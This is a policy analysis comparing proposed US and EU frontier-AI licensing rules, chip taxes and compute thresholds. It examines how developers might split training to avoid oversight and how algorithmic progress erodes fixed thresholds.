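The three main federal bills place their checks at different points. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 (Targeted News Service). The FRONTIER Act has two versions. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the original on July 23 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, who cosponsored the original, leads the revised bill.

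| Bill | Who examines models or developers | Main check | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (revised) | Independent verification organizations | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organizations | Approval before release | Approval can be withheld |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside companies | Testing before internal or external deployment, against government standards | Commerce Secretary can block release and issue emergency orders |

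The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues. In all three bills, the main check comes after training, when a developer wants to use or release the finished model. The check comes earlier under the SAFE AI Act than under MONITOR because it also applies when a company wants to use a model internally, such as to write code for the next one.

The SAFE AI Act could also restrict training itself. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the Commerce Department, require developers to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development. Training compute and R&D compute are both inputs, so the office could presumably limit either. Hashim and colleagues think it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of the bill's measures would take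 18 months to start. If the largest training run kept growing fourfold a year, it would be eight times as large by then.

The original FRONTIER text defines a large frontier developer as one that has trained or begun training a model above the threshold, and has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. It must publish a risk framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period are "very large" and face assessments by independent verification organizations. The bill's licenses would go to these organizations and would be issued by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

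How much a license slows development depends on when approval is required. Suppose a developer does back-to-back 100-day training runs on the same cluster, and an agency takes 30 days to review each one. If the review comes before release, each model is released 30 days later, but the developer still completes 3.65 runs a year. That falls to 2.8 if the review comes between runs and the chips sit idle. In practice, the developer would try to apply for the next run while the current one was underway. The review would then cause little delay unless the agency insisted on seeing the latest model's test results first.

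A developer that is refused permission to train keeps the money it would have spent on the run, and the dangerous model is never made. If the agency refuses permission only at release, the developer already has the model and could use it to speed up its own research, unless the law covers internal use. Someone could also steal the model. But waiting until release lets the agency test the model instead of guessing what it will be able to do.

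### Inspections and penalties

After approving a run, the agency must check that the developer keeps to the license terms. It could require a weekly count of operations, compare the count with the cloud company's records, and visit the data center without warning. On most visits, an inspector would check the number and type of chips against the application, select some jobs from the log, and ask the engineers to explain them. To protect trade secrets, inspectors could examine code on the developer's premises without taking a copy.

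Since August, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and information from a developer and to evaluate the model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious problem, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine developers for breaching their main duties, giving false answers or refusing access. For a company with turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine of 3 percent is €1.5 billion.

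A penalty for unlicensed training has to be large compared with the value of the model. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory federal testing of models above a compute threshold before developers could put them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The fine for violations would be at least $1 million a day, as summarized in Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which is a thousand times New York's daily fine for failing to register. But at that minimum rate, a developer that broke such a rule for all 100 days of a run would owe $100 million, less than the $140 million it would pay for the compute. A company that expected to earn billions from the model might accept the fine.

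An order to stop is harder to treat that way. The agency could suspend the run, tell cloud companies to cut off the developer and refuse its later applications. It would need lesser penalties for honest mistakes, such as exceeding a limit by 3 percent after misjudging utilization, than for deliberate evasion, such as hiding a second cluster. Reducing penalties for developers that promptly report their own violations would also give the agency better information.

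### Staff, expertise and delay

A licensing agency needs staff with rarer skills than a tax agency does. A customs officer can classify a shipment by looking up the chip's model number, but someone assessing a training run has to understand machine learning, computer security and dangers such as biological weapons. People with these skills can earn far more at the companies they would examine.

The workload depends on how many applications developers submit. If ten specialists spend two months on each, 15 applications a year would take 25 people working full-time, and 100 would take about 167. Fifteen applications a year is close to Kumar and Manning's forecast for a threshold that rises with the largest run, but a fixed threshold could eventually bring in many more. The agency would also need inspectors, lawyers and people to set the technical standards.

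Hiring private assessors would let the agency start with fewer staff, but few assessors are available. According to the Washington Examiner article, the best independent work comes from a few small organizations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and licensing verifiers would attract money and talent to the field. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also call for rapid growth in the number of auditors, with oversight of their work and clear liability rules. Demand is already rising, since the White House has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, as Hashim and colleagues report.

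Private assessors also need supervision. If developers choose and pay them, a lenient assessor may get more business than a strict one. The July FRONTIER text would require verification organizations to be independent of the AI industry and to disclose their funding. An organization would lose its license if models it had verified proved to have inadequate protections, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. It could also lose its license if its methods became obsolete. The government would have 180 days to write the rules, and would then have to review the first applicants before they could assess developers.

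| | Chip tax | Training license |
|---|---|---|
| Main information | Type, number and value of chips | Planned operations, developer's safeguards, test results |
| Main staff | Customs officers, tax auditors | AI researchers, security specialists, inspectors |
| Existing system | Customs entries and excise returns | A few testing offices and voluntary reviews |
| Usual delay for the company | Little, since chips can clear customs before final payment | Weeks or months for each approval |
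| Effect of too few staff | Some tax goes uncollected | Applications wait, or officials approve them without much study |

The current voluntary process gives a rough idea of the shortest likely delay. A June 2026 executive order asks developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A mandatory review would probably take longer, because a refused developer could appeal and the agency would need written reasons that would satisfy a court.

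Delay can help a government that wants to slow AI, but an accidental backlog is a poor way to do it. A harmless weather model may wait as long as a frontier model. A large laboratory can use its chips for inference while it waits, whereas a small company with one project may run out of money. Congress could set a deadline for decisions, but it would also have to say what happens if the agency misses it. Automatic approval would help developers whenever the agency was short of staff, while automatic refusal would block training runs just because the agency had too few people to review them.

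## Handling training that is split up

With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a developer needs a license for a run of 1.5 × 10^26 but not for three runs of 5 × 10^25. If the three smaller runs can produce the same model, the threshold restrains only developers who don't divide the work. Bank regulators face a similar problem. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers break up their deposits to avoid the report, a crime called structuring. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses the term "compute structuring" for dividing a training run into smaller workloads and placing them with different cloud companies to avoid oversight.

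Developers also divide training for ordinary reasons. One site may not have enough electricity, a subsidiary may have its own chips, and nearly every model goes through several stages. A law can't forbid all of this, so it needs an aggregation rule that adds up the compute used in each part. The rule is fairly easy to write for work spread across data centers, harder for work spread across companies and countries, and hardest when one model helps to train another.

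### Several data centers

In ordinary large-scale training, many copies of a model learn from different data at the same time. After every step, the chips combine what the copies have learned so that all of them stay identical. This requires extremely fast connections, which is why developers have put so many chips in one place.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, showed that the copies can go much longer without contact:

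1. Each cluster starts with the same model and trains it on its own data for many steps.
2. It then sends out only the total change in the model's parameters.
3. The system averages the changes from all the clusters and uses the result to update the shared model.
4. Each cluster continues from the updated model.

With eight clusters, this method performed as well as ordinary training while sending 500 times less data, but fast clusters still had to wait for slow ones. A Google team removed the wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Its coordinating program updates one part of the model at a time, using results from whichever clusters are ready. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained in eight groups, averaged 69.8 on text tests, against 70.1 for ordinary training, and needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The groups can also use different generations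 of chips. The team's largest model had 9 billion parameters, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions.

These are small models, but frontier developers already train across several sites. Kryś and colleagues give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples, although the distances between the data centers are not public. They call this distributed training because one company coordinates all the sites. In decentralized training, many contributors pool their chips over the internet without a central owner.

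The table takes the largest models trained over the internet from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) and compares them with a model that Meta trained in the usual way and released in 2023. Compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Trained | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
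| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7 |
| Consilience (first run) | Over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | In data centers | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B shows that such a run now needs little bandwidth. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200s and an ordinary connection of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. They alternated between training for 20 minutes and exchanging compressed updates for an average of 70 seconds, so the chips were computing about 94.5 percent of the time. In the run for INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, the figure was about 82 percent.

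Still, Covenant-72B used only about 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP and 1/1,000 of the estimate for Grok-3. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found a similar gap of about 1,000 times between the largest internet-trained models and Grok 4. Internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for frontier runs, but Epoch AI doesn't expect them to catch up this decade. They could reach a fixed threshold sooner. If they kept growing 20-fold a year, they would go from the size of Covenant-72B to 10^26 FLOP in less than two years.

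Finding enough chips would be harder. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak. A network with as much equipment as Bitcoin's, worth roughly $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

Splitting a run can also waste compute. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one cluster to eight was like losing a third of the training compute. If that trend held up to 10,000 clusters, a developer would need six times as much compute for the same result. In Google's newer tests, there was almost no loss with eight groups, so inefficiency probably won't stop a large company from using a handful of sites. It is still an obstacle for a network of thousands.

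When a company splits training across sites it owns or rents, all the clusters update one model, so the law should count operations per model, regardless of where they took place. By contrast, according to Harned in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, one provision of President Biden's revoked order covered a model above 10^26 FLOP only if the training took place in a single data center of a certain size. A developer that split the training between two smaller data centers would have been outside that provision.

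Enforcement is harder because each cloud company sees only its own part of the training run. The agency would have to add up the rental reports for each customer. Kryś and colleagues suggest that the volume and destination of data leaving a cluster could also reveal a shared run, but only if cloud companies pool what they know.

### Several companies or countries

A company can divide a project among subsidiaries, contractors and partners, and existing laws treat these arrangements differently.

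The text of SB 53 in AGORA counts affiliates' revenue toward the $500 million test but has no similar provision for compute. An affiliate is anyone who controls, is controlled by or shares common control with a company, directly or indirectly. A frontier developer is a "person" that has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. California could argue that a parent company "used" the compute its subsidiaries used at its direction, but an explicit provision would make the law clearer.

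The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) deal with contractors more directly. Any development after the start of the main pre-training run belongs to the same model if the provider or someone acting "on behalf of the provider" does it. A company that hires another to do its reinforcement learning therefore has to count that work. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

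US tax law has long dealt with companies that split themselves up to claim the same benefit several times, usually by treating them as a controlled group. In the basic version, a parent company shares one allowance with every corporation in which it holds at least 80 percent of the votes or value. The federal beer tax sets a lower ownership threshold. Small domestic brewers pay a reduced rate on their first 60,000 barrels a year, and brewers linked by more than 50 percent ownership must share a single 60,000-barrel limit.

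A compute law could borrow this rule and add up the operations of every company in a group. A fixed percentage is easy to check, but it can miss companies that cooperate. If three developers each own a third of a joint venture, the venture doesn't belong to any of their groups under a 50 percent test. SB 53's definition, which has no percentage, could reach an owner that holds less than half of a company but directs its work. A licensing law could use both tests and also combine companies that agree to build one model together, whoever owns them. The tax definition leaves out certain foreign corporations, so Congress would have to add them back.

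When training is split between countries, a country can apply its law to training on chips inside its borders, to training by its own companies, or to models sold there. The EU's rules apply to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, even if the company and its chips are elsewhere. But they don't stop a company from training a model and using it only outside the EU.

A US license meant to stop large runs would need to cover American companies' operations worldwide and foreign companies' operations on American chips. It should also count foreign operations toward the total. Otherwise, a developer could split a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations evenly between two countries with the same threshold, and neither government would count more than 7.5 × 10^25 operations. The license would not cover a foreign company that trains entirely abroad, and the US would need an agreement with the other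 government to cover it.

In internet-based projects, it can also be unclear who the developer is. At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B, and people could join without approval. But a validator scored each contribution and chose which ones to use, and a company designed the system. A law could make whoever runs such a system responsible for the total training compute. Kryś and colleagues warn that a fully decentralized network, which nobody had built when they wrote, would have no obvious person to hold accountable and no central point where it could be shut down.

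### Several stages

A developer can train a model with less compute than the threshold and improve it later. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes several ways to do this. The simplest is to continue training on general data. SB 53 and the EU both count such later training by the same developer toward the threshold, and the European Commission counts it even if it happens after the model's release.

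Under a rule that counts a model's cumulative training compute, frequent updates eventually take the model past the threshold. If a model starts at 6 × 10^25 FLOP and each quarterly update uses 10^25, the fifth update takes it past a threshold of 10^26. A licensing agency would have to review that update even though it is small.

The EU guidelines go further than SB 53 on synthetic data, which models generate for training. A developer must count the compute used to produce private synthetic data, including samples it discards. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Public synthetic data doesn't count, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data. Its list of what the total "shall include" may not be complete, so a regulator could argue that this compute counts, and a developer could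 argue that it doesn't.

Developers can also reuse the parameters of earlier models, either by adding new parameters to a trained model and continuing to train it (model expansion) or by merging several trained models into one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that expansion saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute needed to train a new model. The EU guidelines count the compute behind all the reused parameters, so merging three models trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP each gives a total of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. But the guidelines don't correct for the savings from expansion, so an expanded model may be as capable as a model from a larger training run while its true total stays below the threshold.

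Distillation is harder to count because the new model learns from an older model's answers instead of copying its parameters. Suppose a developer trains a "teacher" with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and never releases it. The developer then uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP to generate private answers and train a smaller "student" on them. The EU guidelines count the 3 × 10^25 FLOP but leave out the teacher's training. The student would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but fall well below a license threshold of 10^26.

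Pistillo and Villalobos propose that the law either cover every model distilled from one above the threshold or set a lower threshold for distilled models, perhaps a tenth of the normal one. The tenfold reduction is based on the largest savings they found. In one set of experiments they cite, the best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute than models trained in the ordinary way, which would justify dividing the threshold by only 2.5. A lower threshold could also cover most new models, because many developers now train partly on other models' output.

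If developers need a license before training, the company in this example can't create the teacher without one, but if they need it only before release, the company can keep the teacher private and release the student. Harned noticed a similar possibility in the EU, where a company could keep a teacher off the market, though the Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities. Even a license required before training doesn't cover a student that learns from another company's approved model, unless the law adopts the first of Pistillo and Villalobos's remedies.

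### When another company modifies the model

Cumulative counting could be unfair to people who modify someone else's model. If a university used 10^22 FLOP to adapt an open model trained with 10^26, a simple cumulative rule would treat the university as a frontier developer. SB 53 probably avoids this by counting the compute that the "person" used. But the same wording may also exempt a company that makes a large improvement to a model it didn't create.

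Under a separate EU rule, a company that significantly changes another company's model may become the provider of a new model. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a change is generally presumed significant if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, though the final assessment is case by case. The company making the change often can't know the original figure, so the Commission's guidelines supply fixed amounts to use instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

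An allowance of one third is generous. Three companies could each add 3 × 10^25 FLOP to a 10^26 model without triggering the presumption, together adding 90 percent of the original compute. Pistillo and Villalobos would start counting at 15 percent. They calculate from published scaling laws that 14.4 percent more compute reduces a model's prediction error by about 2 percent, roughly the smallest improvement that researchers can distinguish from chance. They acknowledge that some special training methods are exceptions and produce large gains with 1 percent or less of the original compute.

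A licensing law could set the limit at 15 percent and count all modifications since the last licensed version, whoever made them. The university in the example would still be exempt, because it added only 0.01 percent. The weakness of this rule is that each company would need a record of earlier companies' modifications.

### More compute for each answer

A developer can also train a smaller model and use more compute on each request, for instance by generating many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute per request can make up for about 100 times less training compute. Beyond that, most abilities stop improving. Mathematics and coding are exceptions, where 100,000 to 1 million times as much inference compute can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

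These estimates come from experiments published between 2022 and 2024. Some of them measured how often at least one of many attempts at a problem succeeded. Making many attempts works best when a computer can check the answers, as in coding. Current models already reason at length before answering, so the exchange rate may be different for them.

Inference is also a poor substitute for training compute when a model has many users. Under the scaling rule that Pistillo and Villalobos use, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally needs about 10^11 FLOP per token of output, and one trained with 10^26 FLOP needs about 10^12. If the smaller model uses 1,000 times its normal amount to match the larger one, a 1,000-token answer takes 10^17 FLOP, compared with 10^15 for the larger model. After a billion answers, the extra inference compute equals the compute saved in training.

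A chatbot with 100 million users who each ask ten questions a day would answer a billion questions in one day, while a laboratory that asks the model a million research questions a day would take almost three years to reach that total. Replacing training with inference is therefore most attractive for a company's internal research, which is also the work that a government trying to slow AI would worry about most.

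Pistillo and Villalobos recommend adding the value of this extra inference to a model's training compute. In the example, the smaller model would count as 10^26 FLOP. But a developer can't know in advance how customers will run its model, and someone who downloads an open model can decide to use more inference years later. Pistillo and Villalobos also acknowledge that hundreds of fairly small models could reach the threshold this way, too many for regulators to monitor. A limit on R&D compute would be a simpler way to cover a developer's own research use.

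People can also combine models without further training. Harned describes researchers who had six open models work on the same questions and use one another's answers. The combination beat GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, on an automated test of chat quality. No aggregation rule for training would cover this, because the six models remain separate.

### One project divided three ways

Suppose a developer needs 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to build a model and uses 29,000 H100s for 150 days at 40 percent utilization. The table shows what happens if the developer divides the work among data centers, companies or stages. For a fair comparison, it uses the EU's method of counting compute with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The last column assumes a tax of $6,000 per chip.

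| Division | Largest piece | SB 53 count | EU count | Chip tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rented data centers, 5 × 10^25 each | 5 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | $174 million |
| A parent, its subsidiary and a contractor, 5 × 10^25 each | 5 × 10^25 | Disputed: 5 × 10^25 for each company, or 1.5 × 10^26 for the parent | 1.5 × 10^26 | $174 million |
| Pre-training (7 × 10^25), private synthetic data (6 × 10^25), reinforcement learning (2 × 10^25) | 7 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25, or 1.5 × 10^26 if synthetic data counts | 1.5 × 10^26 | $174 million |

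A rule that counted each run or site separately would miss all three projects. SB 53 clearly covers the first, but whether it covers the other two depends on how a court reads it. The EU method counts all the compute in each case, provided the subsidiary and the contractor are working for the parent.

The second case changes if three unrelated companies take turns improving the model. Under SB 53, each might say it used only 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the EU's rule for modifiers, the second company doubles the original compute and the third adds half of the total it receives, so both exceed the one-third threshold and presumably become providers of new models. A license that then counted the inherited compute would apply to the third company, whose total is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

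### Why a chip tax is harder to avoid by splitting

The chip tax is the same in every row because it depends on how many chips the companies buy. If each of three sites has a third of the chips, the tax on each third is $58 million. Dividing a training run or moving work from training to inference doesn't reduce the tax already paid. If splitting makes training less efficient, the developer needs more chips or more time on them, so avoiding a license could increase its tax. The main exception is a developer that puts some of its chips abroad, where the tax doesn't apply.

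This advantage depends on taxing every chip at the same rate, no matter who buys it. If each buyer's first 10,000 chips a year are exempt, as described earlier, one company that buys all 29,000 pays tax on 19,000, or $114 million. If three companies buy about 9,700 each, they pay nothing, although the same chips can train the same model. A tax rate that rises with the number of chips a buyer owns also creates an incentive to split purchases among companies.

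A controlled-group rule would restore the $114 million if the three buyers had the same parent. The rule wouldn't help if they were independent cloud companies that each bought just under 10,000 chips and rented them all to one developer. Only a tax based on the chips each developer controls would cover that arrangement, and it would require rental records. An exemption for slower chips is safer, because a chip's speed doesn't depend on who buys it.

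## Keeping the tax rate and the threshold up to date

A tax rate or compute threshold starts to become less effective as soon as the law takes effect. Chips become cheaper, so developers can buy more computation with the same money. Training methods and data improve, so developers need less computation to build a model of a given ability. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019, matching AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, took 1/44 of the original training compute. Moore's law, the long-run trend in chip performance, implies an 11-fold gain in hardware efficiency over the same seven years. These gains multiply, so together they would have made it 484 times cheaper to match AlexNet.

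Researchers combine physical computation and better methods in a single quantity:

Effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the number of FLOP the chips perform, and the analyst sets algorithmic efficiency to 1 in a chosen base year. If efficiency rises sixfold in a year, a training run of 10^26 FLOP produces a model as capable as one that would have taken 6 × 10^26 FLOP a year earlier.

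Cheaper chips and better algorithms both weaken a tax, because each lets a developer get more for its money. Only better algorithms weaken a cap on training runs, because a run of 10^26 FLOP is the same amount of arithmetic at any price. Cheaper chips do, however, let more companies reach the cap.

### How quickly algorithms improve

The best-known estimate comes from researchers at Epoch AI and MIT. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for about 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, all tested on standard collections of text. They then fitted a scaling law that improves with time. In simplified form:

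L = (A / N^α) e^(−at) + (B / D^β) e^(−bt)

L is the model's prediction error, N its number of parameters, D the amount of training data and t the number of years since a base year. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the data. The terms e^(−at) and e^(−bt) make the error fall every year even if N and D stay the same. The faster these terms shrink, the faster the algorithmic progress. The compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months (95 percent confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which is close to a threefold improvement each year. This estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out gains from reinforcement learning and other later stages.

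A newer estimate is twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of ability, then related each model's ability C to its training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much ability increases with extra compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, the researchers used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because Meta trained each generation with the same recipe at several sizes. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed to reach a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. But this estimate depends heavily on k. Using the k from either of the two older generations gives a four- or fivefold annual gain, while using the k from the newest gives a twentyfold gain.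 The full range runs from 1 (no gain) to 50.

Other methods give numbers well outside the range of these two. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the fall in what companies charge to run models, removes the part due to cheaper hardware, and arrives at about threefold a year. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only 1.6-fold a year for algorithms alone, with the data and model size held fixed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its estimate on how little compute later models needed to match an ability that an earlier model had reached, but the 60-fold figure depends on subjective weights for different levels of ability.

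Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because followers can copy methods and train on the outputs of a leader's models. The catch-up rate is the relevant rate for a threshold meant to keep a known dangerous ability under supervision.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this literature and finds no single figure very reliable. Developers rarely publish their training compute, few tests stay useful for long, and some of the statistical models assume that every company has equally good methods. Correcting that assumption could make some estimated rates several times slower. The article's best guess, including reinforcement learning and other later training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

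### Do the gains depend on scale?

All these figures are based on the assumption that an improvement is worth the same to every developer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing recent innovations from a small model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the innovations saved less than half the compute, and together they produced less than a tenfold gain, far below the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023.

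The team then compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. It needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 1/29 to reach a higher one. The team extrapolated these results to 2023 along the compute trend for notable models, which lies well below the largest runs of that year. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data accounted for 88 percent of the gains the team could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

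If this is right, part of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from a few old ideas that helped more as developers used more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that measured progress would have been much smaller if compute hadn't grown. A limit on compute would therefore slow algorithmic progress too, and small runs would gain less from new methods than the averages suggest. Both effects would make a threshold last longer.

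There are good reasons not to count on this. The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the conclusions about large models extend the trend by about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also notes that models improved in the year before its article without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

### Three years of a fixed threshold, and five weeks of a fixed tax

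Suppose a model with some dangerous ability requires 10^26 FLOP to train when a law takes effect. With threefold annual gains, a developer could train an equally capable model three years later with 10^26 ÷ 3^3, or about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. With sixfold gains, the developer would need 10^26 ÷ 6^3, or about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than a twentieth of the EU's lower threshold. At the earlier price of $140 million for 10^26 FLOP, the compute in the sixfold case would cost about $650,000, even if chip prices did not fall.

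For the tax, suppose it raises the cost of compute by 25 percent and that a developer's budget stays the same. The developer can then buy only 80 percent as much. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and chips deliver 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, effective compute per dollar grows by a factor of 6 × 1.4, or 8.4, a year. The time t needed to make up the loss is:

8.4^t = 1.25, so t = ln 1.25 ÷ ln 8.4 = 0.105 years, or 38 days

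The tax is offset in a little over five weeks. The 1.4 is an assumption. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the gain at about 1.3-fold a year, which would make the wait 40 days. The rate of algorithmic progress matters more:

| Estimate | Algorithmic gain per year | FLOP needed after three years for what once took 10^26 | Time to offset a 25% rise in compute cost |
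|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6× | 2 × 10^25 | 14 weeks |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 4 × 10^24 | 8 weeks |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 5 × 10^23 | 5 weeks |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 10^23 | 4 weeks |

These figures illustrate erosion and do not forecast how long a tax would delay any model. They assume that progress is steady and that the tax doesn't affect research, but developers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so a tax would probably slow some of that progress. Spending isn't fixed either. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A company whose spending grows that fast would make up the loss sooner.

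After five weeks, the developer still has a fifth less compute than the same budget would buy without the tax, so it remains behind where it would otherwise be. But the tax no longer limits it to the abilities it could afford on the day the tax began. Even this modest effect requires a high rate. If a 25 percent tariff raises the cost of building a data center by 15.6 percent, as CCIA estimates, raising it by 25 percent would take a tariff of about 40 percent.

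### Frontier models below 10^26

The clearest evidence so far that a compute threshold can become outdated came on December 4, 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Kaplan disclosed that most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute and that some models used far less than 10^26 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The total includes reinforcement learning, so the models don't fall below the threshold merely because Anthropic left out the later stages of training.

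A license requirement at 10^26 would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic supported 10^26 as a starting point when it backed SB 53, but since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. It expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most of its competitors because it believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

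Threefold annual progress would offset a tenfold cut in the threshold in about two years, and sixfold annual progress would offset it in 15 months. The lower threshold would also cover many more models, possibly a few hundred by the end of 2028 according to the forecasts described earlier.

The disclosure is limited evidence because it concerns one company that considers itself unusually efficient. It also covers only "most" models, so the largest could still exceed the threshold. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, thinks Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceed it. If so, SB 53 would still treat Anthropic as a frontier developer, whereas a license that applied to each training run separately would cover only those few models. A regulator might also calculate higher compute totals if it counted synthetic data or the training of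 a larger teacher model.

McCandlish also said that compute remains an important basis for AI research. The disclosure therefore weakens the case for a threshold on single training runs more than the case for limiting R&D compute or taxing chips. A developer may need less than 10^26 FLOP for the final run because it used much more compute on the experiments that made the run efficient.

### Schedules, moving thresholds and rising rates

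The simplest remedy is to write a schedule into the original law. Congress could start the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and divide it by three every year. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years. If Congress divided by six and algorithms improved only threefold, it would be eight times too low, and the agency would be reviewing many harmless models.

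The pace of progress also changes. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of model capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning. A schedule based on the previous two years would have been out of date almost immediately.

A threshold that keeps falling eventually becomes unenforceable. After five years of sixfold annual cuts, it would be about 10^22 FLOP, a run that costs roughly $18,000 at today's prices. Universities and hobbyists could pay for that, and no agency could check them all. This is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that the monitored compute has to grow over time or start out large. A threshold can delay the spread of a given ability to small developers, but it can't prevent it indefinitely.

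A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the largest run so far, avoids this problem because it rises with the frontier. But it rises even as the compute needed for a given dangerous ability falls. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, the threshold is 64 times higher after three years, while the compute needed for that ability has fallen by a factor of 27 to 216. A relative threshold suits a government that cares about whoever is in the lead, but it can miss an efficient leader, since a less efficient competitor's larger run may push the threshold above the compute used to train the better model.

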